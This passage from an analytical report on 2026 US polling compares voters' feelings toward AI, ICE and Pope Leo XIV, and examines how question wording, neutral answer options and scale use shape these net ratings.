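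The five readings also miss a large swing, because NBC News didn't ask about ICE between September 2020 and October 2025. The agency's net rating fell from +15 in a YouGov survey for The Economist in February 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, to -13 in a YouGov survey for Yahoo in late June, according to Good Authority's *ICE's popularity is plunging* (2025). The share of adults with a "very unfavorable" view rose from 19% to 40% between those two surveys.

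Democrats drove most of this change. Good Authority, a political science site, traced support for abolishing ICE in a daily tracking poll of registered voters. Between the November 2024 election and early July 2025, support rose from 33% to 58% among Democrats, from 21% to 36% among independents, and by six points among Republicans.

Good Authority explains the fall with the thermostatic model of public opinion, in which attitudes move against the current president's policies. Americans came to favor strict enforcement more under Joe Biden, when border crossings reached a record, and less once Trump began large-scale raids. If this is right, ICE's low rating is partly a reaction to the current administration and could recover somewhat under the next.

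In early 2026, Republicans and Democrats were much further apart on ICE than on AI. PRRI, an institute that studies religion and public life, surveyed more than 5,000 adults from 10 to 18 February. PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026) found that 73% of Republicans viewed ICE officers favorably, compared with 26% of independents and 6% of Democrats. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 67 points, compared with 13 points for AI in the NBC News poll, where 33% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats viewed AI positively.

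The two gaps come from different surveys with different questions, and PRRI asked about officers, not the agency. Even so, wording alone can't explain a difference this large. Party matters somewhat for feelings toward AI and overwhelmingly for feelings toward ICE. For ICE, it matters even more than where people live. Harvard Political Review's *Young Americans are Calling Trump's Immigration "Mandate" into Question* shows that between 76% and 80% of young Democrats in cities, suburbs and rural areas associated ICE with feeling less safe, compared with between 14% and 26% of young Republicans.

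Favorability toward ICE officers had fallen in all three political groups since September 2025, from 78% to 73% among Republicans, 34% to 26% among independents and 10% to 6% among Democrats. It fell more among white non-evangelical Protestants, from 61% to 42%. PRRI also found that 67% of adults and 57% of Democrats viewed their local police favorably, so dislike of ICE doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of law enforcement.

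Ratings of ICE's job performance show the same divide. Marist Poll's *The Actions of ICE, February 2026* (2026) found that in late January, 33% of adults approved of the way ICE was doing its job and 60% disapproved. About 73% of Republicans approved, while 91% of Democrats and 66% of independents disapproved. These figures measure job approval, so they can't be added to the NBC News series, which measures feelings. The Marist poll also found that 27% of Republicans thought ICE had gone too far, up from 20% in June 2025.

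### Pope Leo and his predecessors

Leo ranked first mainly because so few voters disliked him. The same series includes three earlier popes, each rated by all adults instead of registered voters:

| Pope | Date | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) | Don't know or not sure (%) | Net rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| John Paul II | January 1998 | 65 | 23 | 7 | 5 | +58 |
| Benedict XVI | February 2013 | 30 | 42 | 17 | 11 | +13 |
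| Francis | July 2013 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 30 | +30 |
| Francis | December 2013 | 57 | 24 | 5 | 14 | +52 |
| Francis | March 2014 | 55 | 26 | 7 | 12 | +48 |
| Francis | March 2015 | 55 | 24 | 6 | 15 | +49 |
| Leo XIV | March 2026 | 42 | 36 | 8 | 14 | +34 |

Leo's score is ordinary for a pope. The closest comparison is with Francis in December 2013, nine months after his election; Leo had been pope for ten months at the time of the March 2026 poll. Francis's score was 18 points higher, though National Catholic Reporter describes the two as similar. It also calls the 2013 respondents voters, but the toplines show that they were adults in general.

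Lack of recognition doesn't explain the difference between Leo and Francis, because the same share of people, 14%, could not rate each pope. More people were neutral about Leo (36%) than about Francis (24%). Francis's rating had risen 22 points in the five months before December as Americans got to know him, and nearly all of those who formed an opinion liked him. Leo may have had less effect on people who already knew who he was. American voters may also see an American pope as more political, though the poll didn't test this.

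Leo's net rating was still positive in late April 2026, after Trump attacked him that month over the war with Iran. The pope had asked Americans to urge Congress to work for peace, and Trump falsely claimed that Leo had said Iran could have a nuclear weapon. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,560 adults from 24 to 28 April. *Americans have favorable view of Pope Leo* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 41% viewed him favorably, 16% viewed him unfavorably and 43% had no opinion, for a net rating of +25.

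The unfavorable share was twice the 8% in the NBC News poll, while the favorable share was almost the same. Leo's quarrel with Trump may have turned some of Trump's supporters against the pope without winning him new admirers. But the two polls used different questions and populations, so the change could be smaller or larger than it looks. Americans mostly took Leo's side in the dispute. About 66% reacted positively to his appeal for peace, and 57% reacted negatively to Trump's post about him and nuclear weapons.

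Catholics were more likely to have an opinion of Leo, with 61% favorable, 14% unfavorable and 25% without a view. Much of the public's neutrality may therefore be indifference among non-Catholics. But his net rating of +47 among Catholics was the lowest of the four popes in that series of polls, below Benedict's +61 in 2008 and Francis's +88 in 2013. Among all Americans, Leo was one point ahead of Benedict and 30 points behind Francis.

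In late May, Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI and human dignity. *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that an Economist/YouGov survey of 29 May to 1 June put his net rating at +37, the highest of the public figures it covered, and Trump's at -17. This doesn't establish that the encyclical raised Leo's rating, since the earlier +25 came from other pollsters. About 61% of respondents agreed with Leo that aspects of AI can be used for good as long as human dignity is protected, and 65% thought that AI was advancing too quickly.

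### How far each rating could move

Voters without a positive or negative view are the easiest to win or lose, and their share varies widely across the subjects in the poll. If the 6% who were neutral about ICE all came to like it, and nobody else changed their mind, its net rating would rise to -12. If they all came to dislike it, the rating would fall to -24. The same calculation gives a range of -48 to +8 for AI, with 28% neutral or unsure, and -16 to +84 for Leo.

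In April 2018, 30% of adults were neutral about ICE, slightly more than the 27% of voters who were neutral about AI in March 2026. Eight years later, most of ICE's neutral group had become critics, though a group shouldn't be expected to move almost entirely one way. In 2013, people who were neutral or undecided about Pope Francis became more favorable. The size of a neutral group therefore doesn't indicate which way its opinion will move.

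ICE's narrow range also depends on people who have taken a side staying there. They may not, since ICE's rating fell 28 points between February and June 2025. But most voters had a "very positive" or "very negative" view of ICE, and people with such views presumably change their minds less often. AI's rating is easier to move even among people with an opinion, because 45% of all voters felt only "somewhat" positive or negative about it.

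### Whether mild dislike of AI matters

Many of AI's critics may not hold their view very firmly. In March and April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults' spoken answers to open-ended questions about AI. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found that people were using AI and saw its potential, but that concern was widespread. A person with both reactions has to choose one answer in a poll like NBC's, and "somewhat negative" may be the nearest fit.

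About 56% of voters in the NBC News poll had used a product such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in the past two or three months. Only 26% felt positive about AI, so at least 30% had used it recently without feeling positive about it. Some of them may have had little choice, for instance at work.

AI was also not yet a leading concern. When the pollsters asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country, they offered nine choices that did not include AI, and only 1% of voters volunteered any other issue as their first choice. This understates interest in AI because people seldom go beyond the list they hear, but it suggests that few voters would have raised AI unprompted.

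The opposing argument is that the dislike is widespread, even if it isn't strong. Even older men and upper-income voters, who rated AI highest in the published splits, were about evenly divided, at +2. Unlike ICE, AI has no party behind it. Worry also extends beyond the people who dislike AI. About 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits, so at least 11% of voters thought so without feeling negative about it. A later NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults found that 70% were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026).

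Broad, mild dislike of AI probably affects what politicians can safely do more than how people vote. A Republican who criticizes ICE risks angering most Republican voters, while a politician of either party can criticize AI with little risk. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. When the pollsters asked which party would deal better with AI, 20% of voters chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, 24% said the parties were about the same, and 33% said neither would do a good job. On immigration, 80% of voters picked one of the two parties.

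## What a feeling question can compare

Voters in the NBC News poll rated a pope, a federal agency, a foreign country and a technology using the same five answers. Someone who answered "somewhat negative" for both Iran and AI may have meant different things by it. Whether the 14 subjects belong in one ranking depends on what these answers measure.

### Where feeling questions come from

Pollsters were using one scale to rate very different things long before AI. Gallup first used a ten-point scale in the United States in March 1953. It ran from +5 (liked very much) to -5 (disliked very much). *An Analysis of Response Patterns to the Ten-Point Scalometer* (Smith, 1992) examined 188 uses of the scale, covering 26 leaders, 18 countries, 12 voluntary associations, six government agencies and five other subjects.

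The best-known version is the feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, introduced it in 1964, as Brown recounts in a University of Michigan history of the project. It first covered 15 social groups, according to ANES's *1964 Time Series Study*. ANES added presidential candidates in 1968. According to Fiorina, the thermometer is still the main measure of how much Democrats and Republicans dislike each other.

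The NBC News question has five worded answers instead of degrees, but it too asks for a quick overall reaction, without reasons. This approach fits a definition by L. L. Thurstone, quoted in Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981), a review of research on people who answer without a settled opinion. Thurstone defined an attitude as the strength of feeling for or against an object, which could be "any symbol, person, phrase, slogan, or idea". By that definition, the same scale can measure feelings about a pope and a technology.

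Groeneman (2008), in *How Much Do Americans Like Jews?*, argues that direct questions about feelings mislead less than questions about beliefs. In a 1996 Pew survey, 49% of Americans wanted Jews to have less political power, but 53% wanted the same for Catholics and 44% for Protestants. When Pew asked for overall opinions of Jews over the following decade, only 5% to 10% were unfavorable. Without the figures for the other groups, the 49% could be mistaken for hostility toward Jews, which is also a good reason to ask about a whole list.

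Some evidence suggests that ratings match preferences. Weisberg and Miller, in *Evaluation of the Feeling Thermometer*, used a 1979 trial survey in which people rated and ranked five possible presidential candidates. Among the 62 respondents who rated and ranked all five in the same interview, the candidate they rated higher in a pair was also the one they ranked higher 90% of the time. But all five were politicians who might run for the same office. Ranking a pope against a technology is a more unusual task, and ratings may predict it less well.

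### People use the same scale differently

Some people rate nearly everything warmly, and some use more of the scale than others. Wilcox, Sigelman and Cook (1989) found both habits in thermometer ratings of social groups from the 1984 ANES. They concluded that adjusting for them was probably useful in studies of people who support conservative groups, but might not be needed in studies of people who support liberal groups.

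Rating habits are hard to tell from real differences in feeling when nobody knows the true feeling. Researchers have therefore asked people to rate things with a known answer. People disagree on a rating scale even about the sizes of rectangles, according to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *Variation in Response Functions*. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online workers to rate things like the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same circles, so differences in the answers came from how people used the scale, plus some random error. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was general, meaning that it was consistent for the same person across different kinds of question.

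Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers per person describe these habits well. One is a shift, which moves all of a person's ratings up or down. The other is a stretch, which spreads them out or squeezes them together:

rating = shift + stretch × feeling

If the same person rates both AI and ICE, the shift cancels out:

AI rating - ICE rating = stretch × (feeling toward AI - feeling toward ICE)

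If a voter is generous to everything, that generosity doesn't favor either subject. People who use more of the scale still have more influence on the average gap, but this can't reverse the order of one person's ratings.

The question offers only five answers, so two voters who feel the same slight unease about AI can answer differently. If one chooses "neutral" and the other "somewhat negative", only the second lowers AI's net rating. Far more voters gave AI one of the three middle answers than gave ICE one, so AI's rating probably depends more than ICE's on how voters choose among those three.

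The steps between answers may also be uneven. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) includes surveys in which people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units. Their ratings didn't rise in equal steps with actual height. Uneven steps are a problem for a mean score, which relies on the spacing, but not for a net rating, which only requires that people put their feelings on the right side of neutral.

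Strong answers can also be partly habit. On Gallup's ten-point scale, Smith found that 10.9% of answers were -5 and only 2.8% were -4, apparently because some people chose -5 for dislike of any strength. The answers about ICE follow a similar pattern, with 47% "very negative" and 9% "somewhat negative". But Gallup's instructions described only the two ends of the scale, which Smith thought might lead people to choose them, while NBC News offered all five answers in words. The same voters also split almost evenly between mild and strong dislike of AI, so habit alone can't explain why dislike of ICE was so much stronger.

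### What "neutral" can mean

"Neutral" was the most common answer about AI, at 27%. It could mean indifference, mixed feelings or no opinion. Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015), in *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, warn that people use a neutral category in several ways, so some information gets lost.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that many survey respondents have no real position and choose answers more or less at random. ANES had interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and their answers on public issues matched poorly from one interview to the next, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two, but they typically matched about as well.

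Other researchers reanalyzed the interviews and disagreed. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that answers changed mainly because the questions were vague, and that even people with stable views could answer such questions differently each time. Smith's review treats the dispute as partly about definitions, since there is no sharp line between a weak attitude and none. NBC News interviewed each voter only once, so nobody can check how many would describe their feelings about AI the same way a month later.

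The 1% in AI's "don't know" column is a poor guide to how many voters had no opinion. Smith cites experiments in which explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 points. The NBC News pollsters gave an opt-out only to people who didn't know the name, and almost everyone has heard of AI. Voters who knew the name but had never formed a view had little choice except "neutral", which Smith describes in a later study as a "safe haven" for such people.

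Small changes to the scale affect how many people choose the middle. ANES interviewers showed respondents a thermometer card with words beside nine temperatures, which described 50 degrees as "no feeling at all". Weisberg and Miller tested a card with words beside only three temperatures, on which 50 meant "neither warm nor cold". With that card, 24% of ratings were exactly 50, compared with 17% in a survey a few months earlier.

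In the 1978 ANES, several interviewers forgot to ask 227 people to rate the two parties, so staff phoned them afterward. Over the phone, without a card, 38% of the ratings were exactly 50, compared with 29% in person. AI's neutral share may therefore also depend a little on the NBC News poll's mix of phone and online interviews.

A later question in the poll gives a better idea of what voters who were neutral or unsure about AI thought. The pollsters asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks or the reverse, without offering a middle answer, and only 9% of voters took neither side. Since 28% had been neutral or unsure in the feeling question, at least two thirds of them (19% of all voters) took a side in this one. Many of them may have had mixed feelings, though Converse would have suspected that some made up an answer on the spot.

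A neutral rating of a politician is closer to rejection than to support. Weisberg and Miller found that between 16% and 25% of people were willing to vote for a candidate they had rated at 50, depending on which card was used. There is no similar test for AI.

"Neutral" can also be a polite way to hide dislike, a possibility Groeneman raises about ratings of religious and ethnic groups. Some voters might hesitate to tell an interviewer that they dislike the pope, but few would hesitate to say they dislike AI or Iran. Leo's negative share of 8% may therefore be a little low, but the error would have to be very large to account for his 54-point lead over AI.

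### What voters rate when they rate "AI"

The question didn't define "AI", which can bring to mind a chatbot, a data center, a lost job or a company in the news. Someone who likes ChatGPT and someone fighting a nearby data center could therefore be rating different things. The net rating of -20 combines answers about all of them in unknown proportions.

People also give opinions on issues when they can't define the terms involved. In a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, which Smith's review describes, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still had an opinion on the issue. A person can likewise have a real dislike of AI without being able to define it, and may vote or buy accordingly. A low rating therefore can't show which part of AI people object to.

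Other subjects on the list are vague too. "Iran" could mean the government, the people or the war that had just begun, and a rating of Leo could reflect opinions of the man or of the Catholic Church. AI is likely the most varied of them, since a voter could love one use of it and fear another.

### Why one list is better than separate polls

Despite these problems, ratings from one list are much easier to compare than ratings from separate polls, which may use different scales. In Weisberg and Miller's card experiment, some people rated the same five politicians with both cards, about three weeks apart. With the old card, 58% of their ratings were above 50 and 23% were below, a net of +35. With the new card, 43% were above and 33% were below, a net of +10. If one pollster had used the old card for AI and another had used the new one for ICE, the gap between the two net ratings could have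 come entirely from the cards.

The NBC News poll avoids this by using one scale for the whole list. There is also evidence in favor of its random order. In two experiments, *Cognitive and affective bases of opinion survey responses* tested how people's liking for a social group affected their agreement with later, more general statements. Liking the group pushed answers to the next statement in the opposite direction, but pushed answers several items later in the same direction.

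But random order can't correct for the choice of names on the list. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes an experiment by De Ridder, who had people judge the quality of a set of images mixed in with mostly better or mostly worse ones. The surrounding images affected ratings of single images but hardly affected direct comparisons between images. Voters rated AI on a list of mostly politicians and no other technology. If the list had included smartphones and social media, AI's score might have been different, and so might its position relative to ICE.

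### Rating two subjects is not choosing between them

No voter in the poll had to choose between AI and ICE. The ranking comes from adding up separate ratings, and it can differ from the result of a direct choice. The totals in the toplines limit how voters can have combined the two answers:

| How voters rated the two | Lowest possible share | Share if the ratings were unrelated | Highest possible share |
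|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI above ICE | 24% | 43% | 67% |
| ICE above AI | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| Both the same | 0% | 18% | 54% |

AI has a lower net rating than ICE, but if voters' feelings toward the two were unrelated, more voters would have rated AI above ICE than the reverse. This is because 47% of voters gave ICE the worst possible answer, and anyone in that group who gave AI a better one, even "somewhat negative", rated AI higher. AI's five-point lead under that assumption is small enough to be due to chance, and the real ratings are surely related to some degree, so this isn't evidence that voters prefer AI to ICE. It does show that AI can have a lower net rating than ICE without voters preferring ICE to AI.

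Asking voters to choose between AI and ICE would probably divide them by party, because Republicans and Democrats differ much more over ICE than over AI. The answers might reflect opinions of Trump's immigration policy more than opinions of technology.

Public Policy Polling did use direct choices in a January 2013 survey, which Jensen reported in *Congress less popular than cockroaches, traffic jams*. In automated calls, 830 voters chose between Congress and 26 other things, one at a time. One question was "What do you have a higher opinion of: Congress or cockroaches?" Cockroaches won by 45% to 43%, with 12% not sure. Congress lost to 14 of the 26, including head lice (67% to 19%) and Brussels sprouts (69% to 23%), and beat the other 12, including lobbyists (48% to 30%) and North Korea (61% to 26%).

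The survey also asked for people's opinion of Congress, which was 9% favorable and 85% unfavorable, a net rating of -76. That rating alone couldn't have predicted which of the direct choices Congress would win, and those choices don't show how much anyone likes cockroaches. Cockroaches beat Congress by two points, well within the margin of error of about six points for that gap.

It isn't clear how literally people meant these answers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress more unpopular than Donald Trump, head lice* took Congress's wins as a sign that voters had thought about the choices rather than always picking against Congress. That seems fair, but preferring head lice is probably also a way of complaining about Congress. A choice between AI and ICE would sound less like a joke, though voters would still have to decide what standard to apply to both.

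### Feelings, use and judgments of risk

How people feel about something can differ from how they judge what it does. In the NBC News poll, 53% of voters approved of Trump's handling of border security and 56% felt negative about ICE, so at least 9% must have held both views.

The same applies to AI. Only 34% of voters thought its benefits outweighed its risks, while 57% thought the reverse. This result is more negative than that of the feeling question, partly because far fewer people stayed in the middle. People can also use AI while believing its risks outweigh its benefits. Since 56% of voters had used an AI product in the past two or three months, at least 13% of voters had done so despite thinking the risks were greater. If use and opinion were unrelated, the figure would be about 32%.

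Of the three measures, only the feeling question allows a comparison between AI and the other subjects on the list. The pollsters didn't ask whether the benefits of ICE or Pope Leo outweighed the risks. The use question also doesn't distinguish someone who tried a chatbot once in January from someone who uses one all day.

AI use may not have grown as fast as the toplines suggest. They list 56% for March 2026 and 48% for December 2025, but the December figure comes from a different poll, the CNBC All-America Economic Survey. NBC News marks earlier results with a plus sign if they cover registered voters and leaves them unmarked if they cover all adults. The CNBC figures are unmarked, so the comparison is probably between all adults in December and registered voters in March. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, which should lower their use of AI, but also better educated,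 which should raise it.

The CNBC survey had also found 53% in August 2025, so the rise since then is only three points in seven months. The result probably varies by several points from one survey to the next, and some of the apparent winter growth is probably due to that variation. Otherwise, the three figures would mean that AI use fell by five points in the autumn and then jumped by eight in the winter.

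## How AI scores when the question changes

AI's net rating of -20 comes from a question that let voters say their feelings were neutral, and 27% did. Other pollsters in 2026 asked whether people viewed AI favorably or unfavorably, mostly without offering a neutral answer, and AI did better in all of those polls. Its net rating was -11 in April, +20 in July, -9 in September and +1 in October.

### Favorable or unfavorable

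The poll most like NBC's is one Fox News published in April. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly directed the survey of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April. Of these, 751 were interviewed by phone and 250 answered online through a link in a text message. Voters said whether they had a "generally favorable or unfavorable opinion" of seven subjects, presented in random order, and whether they felt that way strongly or only somewhat. They could say they had never heard of a subject, but the question had no neutral answer. About 43% were favorable to AI and 54% unfavorable. The pollsters called it "artificial intelligence technology", which may make people think of a useful tool more readily than "AI" does.

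Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in a survey conducted from 1 to 5 October. A month earlier, the figures were 42% and 51%. Fewer than one in ten gave neither answer in either survey, so Navigator probably didn't offer a neutral option. Both surveys probably covered registered voters, as Navigator's February survey on ICE did.

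AI's best score came from a July HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56% had a favorable view and 36% an unfavorable one. This is hard to reconcile with the other polls, because opinion would have had to rise by about 30 points between April and July and then fall by about as much by September. Sampling error can't explain the difference either, since the margin of error for a net rating from a sample that size is only about four points. HarrisX also found that 72% agreed AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. If voters heard statements like that before giving their overall opinion, they may have rated AI more favorably.

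### Where the neutral voters go

When pollsters remove the neutral option, the positive and negative shares can both rise. The net rating changes only if the people who would have chosen that option split unevenly between positive and negative.

In the NBC News poll, 26% of voters were positive about AI, 27% neutral and 46% negative, for a net rating of -20. If the neutral voters had split evenly, 39.5% would have been positive and 59.5% negative, and the net rating would still have been -20. If they had split in the same ratio as the voters who took a side, about 10 of the 27 points would have been positive and 17 negative, for a net rating of about -27.

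The same arithmetic gives the split needed to match another poll. If x is the number of points that go to the positive side, the other 27 - x go to the negative side. For a net rating of N:

-20 + x - (27 - x) = N, so x = (47 + N) / 2

| Poll | Favorable (%) | Unfavorable (%) | Net rating | Neutral points that would turn positive | Neutral points that would turn negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
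| Fox News, April | 43 | 54 | -11 | 18 | 9 |
| HarrisX, July | 56 | 36 | +20 | impossible | impossible |
| Navigator, September | 42 | 51 | -9 | 19 | 8 |
| Navigator, October | 46 | 45 | +1 | 24 | 3 |

To match the Fox News poll, two thirds of the neutral voters would have had to lean toward AI. That is possible, but the same voters' later answers give reason to doubt it. When NBC News asked about AI's benefits and risks, 34% chose benefits, 8 points more than had felt positive about AI, and 57% chose risks, 11 points more than had felt negative. On that question, the neutral voters seem to have leaned slightly against AI.

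Other things probably contributed to the nine-point difference between the two net ratings. The difference has a margin of error of about ±8 points, or ±9 with the design effect that Marist reported, so chance could account for a good part of it. The rise in the positive share from 26% to 43% is too large for chance to explain, since its margin is only about ±4.

Navigator's October figure would require almost nine in ten neutral voters to lean toward AI, which is hard to believe unless opinion also changed or the samples differed. No split of the neutral voters can produce the HarrisX result, because its unfavorable share is 10 points below NBC's negative share. Some of AI's critics would have had to change their minds too.

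Answer options had an even larger effect on a question about which party would handle AI better. Only 39% picked a party in the NBC News poll, which also offered "about the same" and "neither". In the Fox News poll, 51% picked the Democrats and 46% the Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Few voters can have formed a preference in the seven weeks between the polls, so most of the 97% who picked a party presumably did so because the question offered little else.

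### AI above ICE in the Fox News poll

The Fox News poll also rated ICE, and it appears to be the only other national survey of 2026 that put AI and ICE on one scale. AI came out ahead, at -11 against -16. Six of its seven subjects were also on NBC's list:

| Subject | Neutral, NBC (%) | Positive, NBC (%) | Favorable, Fox (%) | Negative, NBC (%) | Unfavorable, Fox (%) | Net, NBC | Net, Fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
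| AI | 27 | 26 | 43 | 46 | 54 | -20 | -11 |
| ICE | 6 | 38 | 42 | 56 | 58 | -18 | -16 |
| The Democratic Party | 17 | 30 | 42 | 52 | 58 | -22 | -16 |
| The Republican Party | 12 | 37 | 42 | 51 | 58 | -14 | -16 |
| Sanctuary cities | 18 | 33 | 38 | 43 | 55 | -10 | -17 |
| Donald Trump | 6 | 41 | 40 | 53 | 60 | -12 | -20 |

AI was fifth of these six in the NBC News poll and first in the Fox News poll. The seventh subject, Melania Trump, scored higher than all six, at -6. AI had the most neutral voters to redistribute and its favorable share gained the most, while ICE had few and its rating hardly moved. A large neutral group doesn't guarantee a gain, though, since sanctuary cities had the second-largest and most of the difference between the polls was an increase in their unfavorable share.

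Trump fell from second place to last. Little of that drop can be due to timing, because his net job approval in Fox News polls only slipped from -14 at the start of March to -16 in April. Fox News polls may give him somewhat lower ratings, since NBC News put his net job approval at -10 in that same week in March.

AI's five-point lead over ICE in the Fox News poll has a margin of error of about ±8.6 points if feelings toward the two are unrelated. That lead is too small to establish that AI ranks above ICE, and ICE's two-point lead in the NBC News poll is too small to establish the reverse. The two results don't clearly contradict each other, because the seven-point difference between them is within its margin of error of about ±12 points.

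The Fox News poll did not reproduce one of NBC's firmer results, that fewer voters like AI than like ICE. In NBC's March poll, the share of voters who were positive about AI was 12 points lower than the share who were positive about ICE. In Fox's April poll, AI's favorable share was one point higher than ICE's. That reversal is too large to be chance, so NBC's result depends on letting people be neutral. Both polls found that voters feel more strongly about ICE than about AI. In the Fox News poll, about 69% felt strongly about ICE and 37% felt strongly about AI.

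### Good or bad for whom

YouGov's polls measure what effects people expect AI to have, not how much they like it, and the results varied with the answer options. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 6 to 9 March, 16% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly positive, 47% expected them to be entirely or mostly negative, and 27% expected an equal mix (YouGov, 2026). From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about the same thing, but with answers running from "very positive" to "very negative" and "neither" in the middle. In that poll, 31% were positive, 46% were negative and 17% chose "neither".

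The negative share was nearly the same in both polls, while the positive share almost doubled from the first to the second. Many people who see somewhat more good than bad in AI can call its effects "somewhat positive" but probably wouldn't call them "mostly positive". AI's net rating, the positive share minus the negative share, was -31 in the first poll and -15 in the second, and opinion is unlikely to have improved by 16 points in a month.

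*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad. The respondents, who answered online through Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, almost all took a side. The difference is -15, the same as in YouGov's second poll, although both shares were 11 points higher. An even split of the middle group would produce this result, but the polls were six months apart and the match could be a coincidence.

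In both surveys, people were 16 to 18 points more positive about AI's effects on themselves than about its effects on society. YouGov found that 31% expected AI to affect their own life positively and 28% negatively. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

But questions about daily life don't always get mild answers. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone from 19 to 23 March, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought the opposite. When Fox News asked a month later about people's daily lives in general, 38% said AI hurt and 33% said it helped. The positive shares are almost identical, but the negative shares differ by 17 points. A likely reason is that 28% in the Fox News poll answered that AI made no difference. Without that answer, people who notice little effect from AI may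 fall back on a general sense that it is harmful.

Within the Fox News poll, the same voters gave AI very different scores depending on the effect in question:

| Effect of AI on | Helps (%) | Hurts (%) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US competitiveness with other countries | 38 | 32 | +6 |
| Their own personal life | 26 | 30 | -4 |
| People's daily lives | 33 | 38 | -5 |
| The national economy | 27 | 42 | -15 |
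| US job creation | 21 | 56 | -35 |
| People's privacy | 13 | 63 | -50 |

Voters' overall rating of AI, -11, is in the upper half of this range. They seem to give some weight to what they think AI is good for, or at least not to judge it only by its worst effects.

A milder description of AI may also raise its score. In December 2025, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Napolitan News Service (2025) reported that 41% said good, 40% said bad and 14% said neither, so offering a middle answer doesn't by itself give AI a low score. Naming a familiar product probably led people to think of something they use, but timing may also explain the difference, since the poll was taken more than two months before NBC's.

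### Worry and speed

In NBC's later poll of more than 7,000 adults, published in September, 70% were more worried than excited about AI, including 77% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, according to KYMA. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. About 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited.

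The 18-point gap between the two results on worry would disappear if about half of Pew's middle group leaned toward worry when pressed. People can also be both worried and excited. When Quinnipiac asked about the two separately, 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, almost the same as the 65% in the Economist/YouGov poll that also rated Pope Leo. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* adds that 22% thought the pace about right and 1% thought it too slow.

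People who like AI can still want it to slow down. In Navigator's October survey, taken about the time of the AP-NORC poll, 46% viewed AI favorably. If both surveys describe the same public, at least one American in ten liked AI and thought it was developing too fast. The parties are also closer on speed than on most questions about AI. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly. These results measure support for caution and would probably be much the same if AI's net rating were zero.

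### Whether opinion has changed

A pollster can measure a change in opinion only by repeating the same question to the same kind of sample, and NBC News doesn't appear to have repeated the feeling question for AI. The +1 in October and the 70% who were more worried in September therefore don't show a rise or fall from the -20 in March.

Some other pollsters did repeat their questions, and most found opinion of AI getting worse. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, so much of the increase matches a drop in the share without an opinion. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more Americans than in past years believed AI did more harm than good. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites YouGov polls in which negative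 views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

Pew's figures moved much less. Half of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025, and 52% were a year later, a change small enough to be due to chance. On the RMG question, the lead of "good" over "bad" rose from 1 point in June 2023 to 20 in July 2025, then fell back to 1 in December 2025.

Navigator's series is the most erratic. AI gained 10 points between September and October, which is only slightly more than the margin of error for that change if each survey had about 1,000 respondents. Republicans went from +17 in December 2025 to -1 in September and back to +15 in October, and men aged 55 and over went from +10 to -10 to +12. This looks more like a temporary dip in September than a breakthrough in October. AI leaders had called for a slowdown in September, and Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September,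 two days before the October interviews began. Either event could have affected Republicans, but their effects can't be separated from chance in the survey data. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), Daron Shaw, whose firm helps to run the Fox News poll, describes attitudes about AI's efficacy and regulation as still "fluid".

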